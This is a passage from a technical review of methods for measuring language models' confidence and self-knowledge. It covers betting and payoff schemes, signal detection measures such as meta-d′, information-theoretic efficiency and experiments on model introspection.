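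Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as caution combined with a tendency to give confidence too much weight relative to the instructed threshold. Equally well, GPT-4o could have compared its own estimate with the threshold exactly as instructed, but with an estimate of 46% when the scaled answer probability was 80%. The formula would be the same, and the apparent caution would be low confidence. A low bet is ambiguous in the same way, and varying the threshold doesn't resolve the ambiguity unless researchers have an independent measure of the estimate the model used.

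The other models followed the instruction differently, with a multiplier on confidence of 1.49 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma could evidently follow such a rule, but how strongly it responded depended heavily on the wording. Some models, like those Wang and colleagues tested, may hardly respond to stakes.

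### Odds and payoffs

A more literal way to make a model bet is to ask it for odds. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024. After each of 187 yes-or-no questions about causes, they asked the model for fair odds that its answer was right, and added that another person could take either side of the bet for a dollar. This gives a bettor with real money at stake a good incentive to be honest. If the bettor is 80% confident but quotes even odds, the other person can bet on the answer and, if the 80% is accurate, win 60 cents on average. If the quoted odds are too high, the other person can bet against the answer instead.

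GPT-4o quoted even odds, which imply 50% confidence, on 55% of the questions. With a shorter prompt that asked only for fair odds, it did so 81% of the time. Yet it was right on 67% of these questions, and when asked for a score out of 100 it gave 95 or more on 40% of them. Pawitan and Holmes suggest that it misunderstood the question, perhaps because they had told it to be brief. They also point out that after quoting even odds it kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. But someone who is 50% sure of a yes-or-no answer has no reason to change it, so this is limited evidence that the model misunderstood.

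The other two models seem to have interpreted the word "odds" differently from each other. GPT-4 Turbo gave even odds or lower on every question, while Mistral gave higher than even odds on nearly all of them. The researchers inverted odds below one to make the models comparable, but the odds still had no significant link with accuracy for either model. For these models, the language of betting was more ambiguous than words like "confident", whose ambiguity Persaud hoped bets would avoid.

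More recent work uses payoffs to score the stated number. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, imagine a user who reads a model's stated confidence *s* and uses the answer only if *s* is at least some threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), and ignoring the answer earns nothing. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages the result over every threshold from 0 to 1. The user relies on the answer for all thresholds up to *s*, so a right answer scores *s* and a wrong one scores

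$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

Under this rule, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −1.40, and one given with 99% confidence scores −3.62. If the stated confidence is *s* and the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest when *s* equals *p*. The rule therefore rewards reporting confidence precisely and honestly, unlike a single choice between a high and a low bet.

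Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. Every model scored above zero on medical exam questions but below zero on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, where this imaginary user would have done better to ignore all of them. The score can also differ widely between models with similar calibration error. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model had calibration errors of about 68 and 69 percentage points, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama had given more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%.

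Recalibrating Llama's stated confidence using other questions raised its score to 0.02, so relying on it no longer did harm. It still wasn't useful, because Llama was right 19.4% of the time, and stating 19.4% for every answer would also score 0.02.

In this test, the user makes the bet and the model only supplies a number. BAS therefore measures how useful the model's stated confidence would be to someone who acts on it, but not whether the model would act on it too.

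### Stakes for a system that loses nothing

Betting money gives a person a reason to be careful and honest. The payoff also fixes what their choice means, since it implies how confident they must be to take the bet. In these experiments, a bet has only the second benefit because, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, the model can't receive the money. The stake is a sentence in the prompt, which the model may take into account, ignore or misunderstand.

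Researchers can still use a model's bets to estimate its confidence if its choices respond to the described payoffs as they would if it were maximizing average winnings, whether or not it cares about the points. They have to test this for each model, because GPT-4o adjusted to the thresholds in its instructions while other models ignored stated penalties. A model may also have picked up a dislike of losses from human writing, or caution from its later training, and either would shift its threshold by an unknown amount.

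The no-loss gamble would deal with some of this. A researcher could ask whether the model would rather have a prize depend on its answer being right or on a draw with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance from 50% to 95%. The chance at which the model switches to the draw would estimate its confidence without any mention of a loss. Researchers can also compare ratings with bets more cleanly in models than in people. Questioning the participants in the Iowa task changed how they bet, but a model can give a rating in one conversation and a bet in another, both starting from the same question and answer, so that neither affects the other.

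Bets lose one of their main advantages when the bettor is a language model. Dienes and Seth recommend using bets to test young children and animals because betting doesn't depend on language. Researchers have had three-year-olds bet counters and monkeys bet tokens, and neither could have explained a confidence scale. A model's bet, like its stated confidence, is text produced in response to a prompt. If the model has already arrived at "90%", it can derive the bet from that number, in which case the bet adds no information.

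If a bet reveals more than stated confidence, then among answers with the same stated confidence, the ones the model bets more on should be right more often. The evidence so far suggests that any such gain is small. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, a single hidden number predicted both the bets and the stated probabilities of strong models. Kumaran and colleagues studied Gemma's choices to abstain, using a probe trained to predict whether an answer was right. After they removed what the probe shared with stated confidence and answer probability, the remainder predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is no better than chance. The experiment therefore gave no sign that Gemma's decisions used information about its errors beyond those two signals. But the probe itself predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, so it could have missed something.

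## How to separate knowing when one is right from readiness to say so

A cautious model and a poorly informed one can make the same low bets and give the same low ratings. Psychologists studying perception had the same problem with cautious and eager observers, and used signal detection theory to deal with it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory starts from a two-choice task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. As in the first-order model of confidence, each sentence gives the judge one noisy reading of the evidence, which tends to be higher for positive sentences. The readings for positive and negative sentences form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the curves' averages in standard deviations. The judge answers "positive" whenever the reading exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Moving the criterion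 changes the answers but not the curves, so d′ stays the same.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two proportions are enough to estimate them. The hit rate *H* is the share of positive sentences that the judge calls positive, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of negative sentences that the judge calls positive. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

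where *c* is the criterion and *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A judge with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. A judge with 93% hits and 31% false alarms also has a d′ of 2, but a criterion of −0.5. The second judge is just more willing to say "positive".

The type-1 task is to judge the sentence. The type-2 task is to decide whether one's own type-1 answer was right. In this second task, a hit means saying "sure" about a right answer, and a false alarm means saying "sure" about a wrong one.

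Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A says "sure" on 560 of its right answers and 120 of its wrong ones, so its hit rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 40%. Model B says "sure" on 682 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so its hit rate is 97% and its false alarm rate is 80%. With these rates, the formula gives both models a type-2 d′ of 1.1, but A has a criterion of −0.3 and B has one of −1.4. By this calculation, the two models are equally good at telling when they are right, but B's lower criterion means it is much readier to say "sure".

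### Why the simple calculation misleads

The formula assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that this is a bad assumption because Galvin and colleagues (2003) proved that the two confidence distributions (type 2) can't have this shape if the evidence used to choose an answer (type 1) does.

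The reason is easiest to see when confidence depends only on how far the evidence is from the criterion. Errors come only from the tail of a curve that falls on the wrong side of the criterion, and right answers come from the rest of the curve. Neither part is bell-shaped, and they differ in width.

The distortion is large enough to matter. The rows below describe an ideal observer who gets 70% of two-choice questions right, has no preference for either answer, and uses all the evidence when rating confidence. The rows differ only in how much confidence the observer needs before saying "sure".

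| Confidence needed | "Sure" when right | "Sure" when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 78% | 0.48 |
| Medium | 45% | 21% | 0.68 |
| High | 10% | 2% | 0.79 |

Type-2 d′ rises by more than half although the observer's knowledge stays the same, so it still varies with the observer's readiness to say they are right, an effect it was supposed to remove.

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a repair in 2012. They accept that the type-2 curves have awkward shapes, and use the fact that the type-1 curves determine those shapes exactly. Their measure, meta-d′, is the type-1 sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the hits and false alarms actually seen in the confidence ratings. For an observer with no preference for either answer, it is the value of *m* that solves

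$$H_2 = \frac{\Phi(m/2 - t)}{\Phi(m/2)}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{\Phi(-m/2 - t)}{\Phi(-m/2)}$$

Here $H_2$ and $F_2$ are the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *t* is how far the evidence must be from the criterion for the observer to say "sure". The two equations have two unknowns, so one pair of rates is enough to solve them.

If models A and B were answering two-choice questions, meta-d′ would be about 1.9 for A and 2.6 for B, so B would be better at knowing when it is right. An observer with A's evidence who said "sure" as freely as B would get a lower type-2 d′ than A, so B must have better evidence to match A's type-2 d′.

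AUROC, which many studies of language models use, gives the opposite ranking, with 0.70 for A and 0.59 for B. It needs no assumption about bell curves, and Fleming and Lau describe it as free of bias, which holds when ratings are finely graded. When the only choices are "sure" and "not sure", most of B's answers get the same rating, which pulls its AUROC towards 0.5. This matters in practice because many models use only two or three points of whatever scale they are given.

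### The ratio of meta-d′ to d′

An easier task gives people more evidence both for choosing an answer and for judging how confident to be in it. Someone who guesses on every question has a d′ of zero and can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. To compare judges across tasks, researchers therefore divide meta-d′ by d′ and call the result metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio.

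A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as an ideal observer could make them from the evidence behind the answers. At 0.7, the ratings reflect a sensitivity 30% lower than the answers do, as if some evidence had been lost between answering and rating. A ratio above 1 means the ratings contain more information than the first-order model allows. The judge may have gathered more evidence after answering, or used a separate source, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. Models A and B each have a d′ of 1.05 under the two-choice assumption, so their ratios would be 1.8 and 2.5.

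Meta-d′ falls when a judge's evidence gets noisier on the way to the rating, and also when a judge has good evidence but keeps changing how much confidence counts as "sure", so we can't tell from a low value which one happened. It also assumes that all the questions are about equally difficult. Experimenters can arrange this with flashes of light, but it is hardly ever true of a question set for language models.

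*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using six large human datasets. All 17 fell, as they should, when Rahnev altered some of the ratings by lowering confidence one point for right answers and raising it one point for wrong ones. In one dataset, altering 2% of trials lowered average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

Rahnev then checked whether each measure changed with things that should not affect it. Meta-d′ rose by an average of 2.5 standard deviations from harder to easier versions of a task, and AUROC rose by 2.3. The ratio meta-d′/d′ fell by only 0.18, so dividing by d′ removes most of the effect of difficulty but slightly overcorrects. The ratio also depended somewhat on people's readiness to report confidence. It rose by 0.27 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident,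 while AUROC rose by 0.51.

The worst results were for reliability. Rahnev compared people's scores on different days, using a statistic that is 1 when the scores agree perfectly. For the ratio, it was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and only 0.42 with 400. For average confidence, it was above 0.86 however many trials he used. How readily people express confidence seems much more stable than how well that confidence tracks their accuracy, or at least much easier to measure.

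Some of these problems are less worrying for language models, because their performance doesn't vary from day to day and researchers can ask them 10,000 questions. But studies that split the questions by subject soon have only a few hundred per group, and the ratio is least reliable with so few.

### Two-choice tasks with language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) is the cleanest application so far because it uses tasks that fit the theory. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model saw 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. Each cell gives the ratio, then AUROC.

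| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.55 |

All the ratios are reliably below 1. DeepSeek's ratio hardly changes from task to task, while its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.57. Its d′ falls from 3.2 to 1.3 over the same tasks, so it most likely had less evidence to work with and used about the same share of it. The two measures can also rank ratings differently. DeepSeek's ratings on positive and negative sentences have a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral's on spoken and written ones.

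AUROC is more useful for deciding which of DeepSeek's answers to check, because a rating that barely separates right answers from wrong ones is of little help, however efficiently the model produced it. The ratio is more useful for comparing how well models judge their own answers. The coarse ratings may also have lowered some AUROCs, since outside the first task Mistral used essentially two of the scale's five points.

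Servajean and Servajean also measured the type-1 criterion without asking for confidence. They told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In every task, GPT-5 became much more reluctant to give the risky answer. When it judged speech and writing, its criterion was −1.21 with the warning on one answer, −0.13 with no warning and 1.00 with the warning on the other. The criteria for DeepSeek and Mistral mostly moved in the same direction, but by less.

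GPT-5's decisions respond to stakes, so it would suit a test of whether stated confidence reports readiness to commit. However, changing the prompt did not perfectly separate readiness (the criterion) from sensitivity (d′), which also differed by about 40% between one warning and no warning on the missing-word task.

### How the rating scale changes the result

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked whether the scale affects how informative confidence ratings are. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those.

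They report that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model. GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and the ratio for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Raising the bottom of the scale made the results worse, and GPT-5.2's ratio dropped to 0.69 on a scale from 60 to 100.

These figures need careful interpretation because Dai and Wang's formula for meta-d′ is the simple type-2 calculation. They count a rating as "sure" if it is more than 90% (or, in a second version, 95%) of the way up the scale, then subtract the two *z* values. As in the ideal observer example, the result changes with readiness to say "sure" even when knowledge stays the same.

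A fixed cut-off also falls in different places on different scales. With the 90% cut-off, only a 10 counts as "sure" on a scale from 0 to 10, but both 19 and 20 do on a scale from 0 to 20. A rating of 95 counts as sure on a scale from 0 to 100, but it is only 87.5% of the way up a scale from 60 to 100, so there it counts as unsure. A model that kept giving 95 whatever the scale would appear to have switched from sure to unsure on all those answers. The models did stay clustered near the top of the scale, so part of the measured decline could come from the cut-off.

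The clustering is well supported and doesn't depend on the measure. We won't know whether 0 to 20 is the better scale until someone repeats the comparison using all the rating levels.

### Where the assumptions fail for open-ended answers

Most questions that people ask language models have more than two possible answers. A model asked who wrote a book can give any name, so the type-1 task has neither the two answer curves nor the hit rate needed to calculate d′.

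Researchers have sometimes treated "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining variation comes from differences in width between the two confidence distributions. In his data, ranking the conditions by the ratio gave almost the same order as ranking them by that difference in width, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

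He had used the ratio this way himself, and one of his experiments shows the drawback. He had earlier found Llama 3 8B least efficient on science questions, so he trained it to separate its confidence in right and wrong science answers more widely. None of his four pre-registered predictions held. His earlier analysis used a compressed copy of the model, which stores its weights less precisely, but he tested the training on uncompressed ones.

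*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested both versions of the untrained model on the same 3,000 questions. In arts, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was the lowest of four subjects in the compressed version (0.61) and the highest in the uncompressed one (1.54). In geography, meta-d′ barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.52, but d′ rose from 0.41 to 0.65, so the ratio fell from 1.21 to 0.80. Because d′ is small and uncertain, dividing by it can turn a minor change into a reversal.

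AUROC ranked the four subjects in the same order in both versions, and Cacioli recommends it for that reason. But with only four subjects, two random orderings would match one time in 24.

For open-ended questions he now uses an information measure that needs no type-1 decision. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

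The ratio is the fraction of the entropy of right and wrong answers that knowing the confidence removes. It is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 if confidence fully determines whether it is. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* applied measures from this family to people matching faces.

On the information measure, model A scores 12% and model B scores 7%, although the two were equal on type-2 d′ and B was higher on meta-d′. The information measure describes the ratings as given, and if a model rates 92% of its answers "sure", those ratings can't convey much. Meta-d′ estimates the evidence behind the ratings. A user who only sees B's ratings should prefer A, but asking B for finer ratings might well reverse that preference.

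Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, collecting 224,000 answers. He measured confidence by the average log probability of the answer's tokens, not by a number the model stated. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, this measure removed between 15% (Gemma 2) and 30% (the base version of Llama 3) of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct. Science and technology was the weakest subject for all four models. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for the Llama base model and 17 for Gemma.

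He also withdrew a finding from earlier versions of the paper, that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence. The program that marked the answers had rejected 53% of the answers people judged right from one model and 26% from another, mostly because it couldn't find a correct name inside a longer sentence. With better marking, Mistral 7B rose 13 points in accuracy and fell from first to third of four in informativeness, and the pattern disappeared. Such marking errors can distort any type-2 measure, because when a right answer is marked wrong, justified confidence counts as a false alarm. In a further check, people judged that 18% of the answers the corrected program had marked wrong were right.

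### Asking models whether they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) kept the simple type-2 d′ for open-ended trivia, reasoning that meta-d′ requires two choices. They asked the model each question in one conversation and asked in another whether it knew the answer.

Their results show why some correction for readiness is necessary. Gemini 3 Flash's "yes" or "no" matched whether it answered correctly on 90.7% of questions, the highest of any model they tested. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have done better by always saying "yes". Its type-2 d′ was 0.68, below GPT-5.2 at 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95.

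GPT-5.2 and Claude are close to real examples of models A and B. Based on the published rates, GPT-5.2 said it knew the answer to 95% of the questions it got right and 77% of those it got wrong. For Claude, the figures were 84% and 53%. Their type-2 d′ is nearly identical, but they may differ in more than caution. If the distortion runs the same way as in two-choice tasks, GPT-5.2 is the better judge of its own knowledge. No accepted method can check this for open-ended questions.

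The difficulty arises because "yes" or "no" answers give only one pair of rates. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to keep or withdraw each answer, acknowledges that this choice may measure response style as much as self-monitoring. Its planned next version uses graded ratings. Park and colleagues got graded ratings for open models from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". By that measure, the original Qwen2.5 models had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68.

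Training Qwen2.5 3B for calibration cut its calibration error from 73% to 2% but raised type-2 d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. Rewarding the model instead when its "yes" or "no" matched its performance raised type-2 d′ to 1.02.

### High scores without self-knowledge

A high type-2 score doesn't show where the confidence comes from. Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-choice questions, half easy and half hard. It gets 90% of the easy ones right and is at chance, 50%, on the hard ones. It marks every easy answer "sure" and every hard answer "not sure". It is then "sure" on 450 of its 700 right answers, a hit rate of 64%, and on 50 of its 300 wrong ones, a false alarm rate of 17%.

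This model's type-2 d′ is 1.33, higher than that of A or B. Its meta-d′ is about 2.1 and its ratio about 2, which would normally suggest that it has extra evidence about its own answers. But within each half, it gives every answer the same rating, so its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who knew which questions were hard could produce the same ratings without seeing the answers. Nearly all the ratios reported for language models come from question sets of mixed difficulty and may be too high for this reason.

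Park and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts by teaching a small Qwen model invented facts, so that familiarity from its original training couldn't help. Their method raised the model's type-2 d′ on those facts from 0.20 to 0.65. However, they taught it half of the question-and-answer pairs, and it got 51% of the questions right. If the right answers were mainly the ones it had been taught, it could have scored well just by recognising questions from that training. Comparing confidence ratings only among the taught questions would be a better test.

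A good score can also come from first-order evidence. Cacioli's signal was just the probability of the answer's tokens, which he calls a measure of fluency, and its AUROC reached 0.85 without the model evaluating anything. A system that reported only the strength of the evidence behind its answer would get a ratio of exactly 1. Servajean and Servajean therefore make no claim about whether their models monitor themselves or imitate people who do.

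A low score does not prove that a report is unfaithful either, because the calculation does not include the internal state that a faithful report has to match. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who hallucinates a target and reports high confidence in having seen it. The experimenter records a false alarm, although the person has described the experience accurately. A language model with a badly mistaken internal estimate would also score poorly, even if it reported that estimate exactly.

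## When a report counts as evidence about an inner state

Grading a model's answers shows how well its stated confidence tracks the truth, but not whether that confidence describes anything inside the model. Consciousness scientists face a harder version of this problem, because they usually have to ask people what they are experiencing. They still put considerable trust in the answers. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, cite a survey in which consciousness scientists generally preferred people's own reports to measures of performance or brain activity. People's confidence in having answered correctly was among the scientists' four preferred measures.

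### Why psychologists rely on reports and doubt them

Suppose a colour word flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and a viewer has to say which word it was. Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle pointed out in 1984 that "unaware" can mean two things in this case. A word is below the subjective threshold if viewers claim to be guessing, and below the objective threshold if they do no better than chance. Viewers often beat chance while claiming to guess. This counts as unconscious perception if researchers judge awareness by what viewers say, but as awareness if they judge it by accuracy.

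What viewers report and how accurately they respond can both be misleading tests of awareness. A cautious viewer may say "guessing" even after a faint glimpse. But if accuracy proves awareness, then GY, the man with blindsight, was aware of patterns he insisted he couldn't see.

Later researchers asked for graded ratings. On the Perceptual Awareness Scale, people rate how clearly they saw something as no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience or a clear experience. In 2010 Kristian Sandberg and colleagues compared it with confidence ratings and bets, using shapes that viewers could barely see, and concluded that the visibility scale was the best of the three. Dienes and Seth objected that such a scale can measure the wrong experience. Someone may clearly see a flash and have no idea what shape it was, whereas a confidence rating applies to the judgement itself.

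The philosopher David Rosenthal argued in 2019 that confidence is a poor measure of awareness. A person can be sure of an answer without having seen anything, for instance after learning that their guesses tend to be right. Perez and Long note that he calls people's reports of their experience the "last word" on consciousness, while accepting that attention and other factors can bias them. Jorge Morales and Hakwan Lau replied that confidence is imperfect but reports of visibility aren't systematically better. This dispute matters if someone treats a model's confidence as a sign of awareness, but not if they use it to choose which answers to check.

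The best-known attack on self-reports came from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would after hearing only a description of the situation, because both draw on the same general theories about why people do things.

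They criticized people's reports of causes, but accepted that people know a good deal about their current feelings. For a model, "I'm 90% sure" describes a state, while "because I remember reading it" describes a cause and is more open to their criticism. Eric Schwitzgebel later questioned reports of current experience too. For example, most people think they see a wide area clearly until they stare straight ahead, move a playing card in from the edge of their vision, and find how far inwards it has to come before they can name it.

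Gualtiero Piccinini replies that a person can serve as an instrument for measuring their own states, and that scientists can test this instrument as they test others. Maja Spener suggests starting with abilities that depend on introspection and whose success others can check. For instance, if someone tells an optician that one lens looks sharper, they should be able to read smaller letters with it.

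These arguments suggest four checks on a report. The state should cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The report should contain information that an outsider couldn't infer as easily. It should respond to that state in particular, and asking for the report should not change the state.

### Whether the state causes the report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a deliberately light definition of introspection, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They attributed the description to imitation of human writers.

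They did, however, accept Gemini's report of its own temperature as a minimal case of introspection. At a low setting, Gemini correctly inferred from its consistent, predictable replies that its temperature was "relatively low". They counted this as introspection because the temperature had shaped the text on which Gemini based its judgement.

Lindsey (2026) sets stricter conditions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The influence must run through the network's activations rather than through text the model has already written, which excludes the temperature example. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

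He used a form of steering called concept injection. He recorded a Claude model's activations after "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make "yes" answers more common, so a general bias towards agreeing can't explain the result.

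Such a report is informative only when the model answers "yes". If half the trials contained an injection and the model detected 20% of the injections with no false alarms, a "no" would lower the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

The evidence of a causal link is at least as good for stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence ratings by swapping activations between questions while keeping the text the same.

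### What an outsider could work out

A report can pass the causal test and still give an overseer no new information. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give an example in which someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The patient can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues require a demanding form of privileged access, counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

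They tested the temperature example on two GPT and two Gemini models. The models nearly always called their temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a "factual" one, whatever the actual temperature. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and did no better than chance on either.

The experiment undermines the temperature example, but temperature is an unusually bad candidate for introspection. Software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the activations hold no direct trace of it, and the model can only infer it from its effects on the text. Confidence, unlike temperature, could be present in the activations.

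Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, provide the main evidence that models have some privileged access. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character, and trained GPT-4o on the same data about Llama's replies. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time, despite being the stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

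*Looking Inward* suggests that a model predicts a feature of its own reply by internally running the prompt and then reading off the feature. That would explain why the models failed when the replies were longer, such as when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write. Models also lost their advantage over other models in predicting their own behavior on the task closest to confidence, which was to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer. Llama scored 74.5% when predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% when predicting Llama.

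One reason for caution in comparing models is that some pairs make more similar predictions than others. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this similarity and concludes that the models it tested have no special access to what they know about grammar.

Another model can predict whether a model's answers are correct about as well as the model itself can, or better. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. When they saw only the question, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These figures are weak evidence because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about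 as well. The results are more informative when the models also saw the answers. Qwen then judged both its own answers and Llama's better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

A model's activations could still hold private information that this kind of comparison hides. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. One model's results would then correctly predict the other's 80 times, without any information specific to the other model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at the questions on which only one of two models was right. They trained probes to predict a model's success from either its own activations or another model's, recorded as each model processed the question. The model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths.

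The selection favours a model's own activations, because a probe that has partly learned to track the other model's success will be wrong on these questions. The 5% advantage may therefore be an overestimate. But the same selection produced no advantage in maths, so it can't easily explain the whole effect. A plausible reason for the difference is that models have learned different facts but fail on similar maths problems. The model also may not use the information a probe can read from its activations when it states its confidence.

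A report can fail the outsider test and still be faithful, just as a thermometer still measures the temperature when a weather forecast has predicted its reading. However, an outsider's success removes one reason for asking the model instead of the outsider.

### Something unusual, or this state in particular

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, but nobody calls it introspection when a model judges whether a film review is positive. They want evidence that a model represents its own states as such. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations get too large could reliably detect injected changes without representing those activations as the model's own states.

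Their main experiment concerns Lindsey's design, in which some trials contain an injection and the others are normal. "Someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the model's accuracy can't show which one it detects. They added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations alone and uses only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it.

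When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had to choose between an injected thought and no intervention, they seemed to reproduce Lindsey's result, with few false alarms on normal trials. But they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama scored near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

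The experiment shows that "I detect an injected thought" is poor evidence of an injection, but the models may still have been right about being in an unusual state, since a prompt about an obsession changes their activations too. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which did name the concepts they detected.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) count detecting an internal anomaly as a form of introspection if the model's report depends on the anomaly in the right way. They gave three models a prompt with ten marked tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which one had changed. The models picked the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guesses. The models rarely picked it when the researchers wrote the concept into the text at that position,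 so an odd word alone doesn't explain the result. But the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier tests, and Llama 3.1 8B also reported a change on 37% of the trials that had none.

Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found no evidence that eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters could tell when their own computation had been changed. When he asked them, their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. In the two models for which he reports probe results, probes detected the change from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower after a change, with an AUROC of 0.647. A model's confidence can therefore contain information that its answer doesn't. The drop in confidence may not be specific to the change, though, because anything that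 disrupts a model could make it less sure of whatever it says next.

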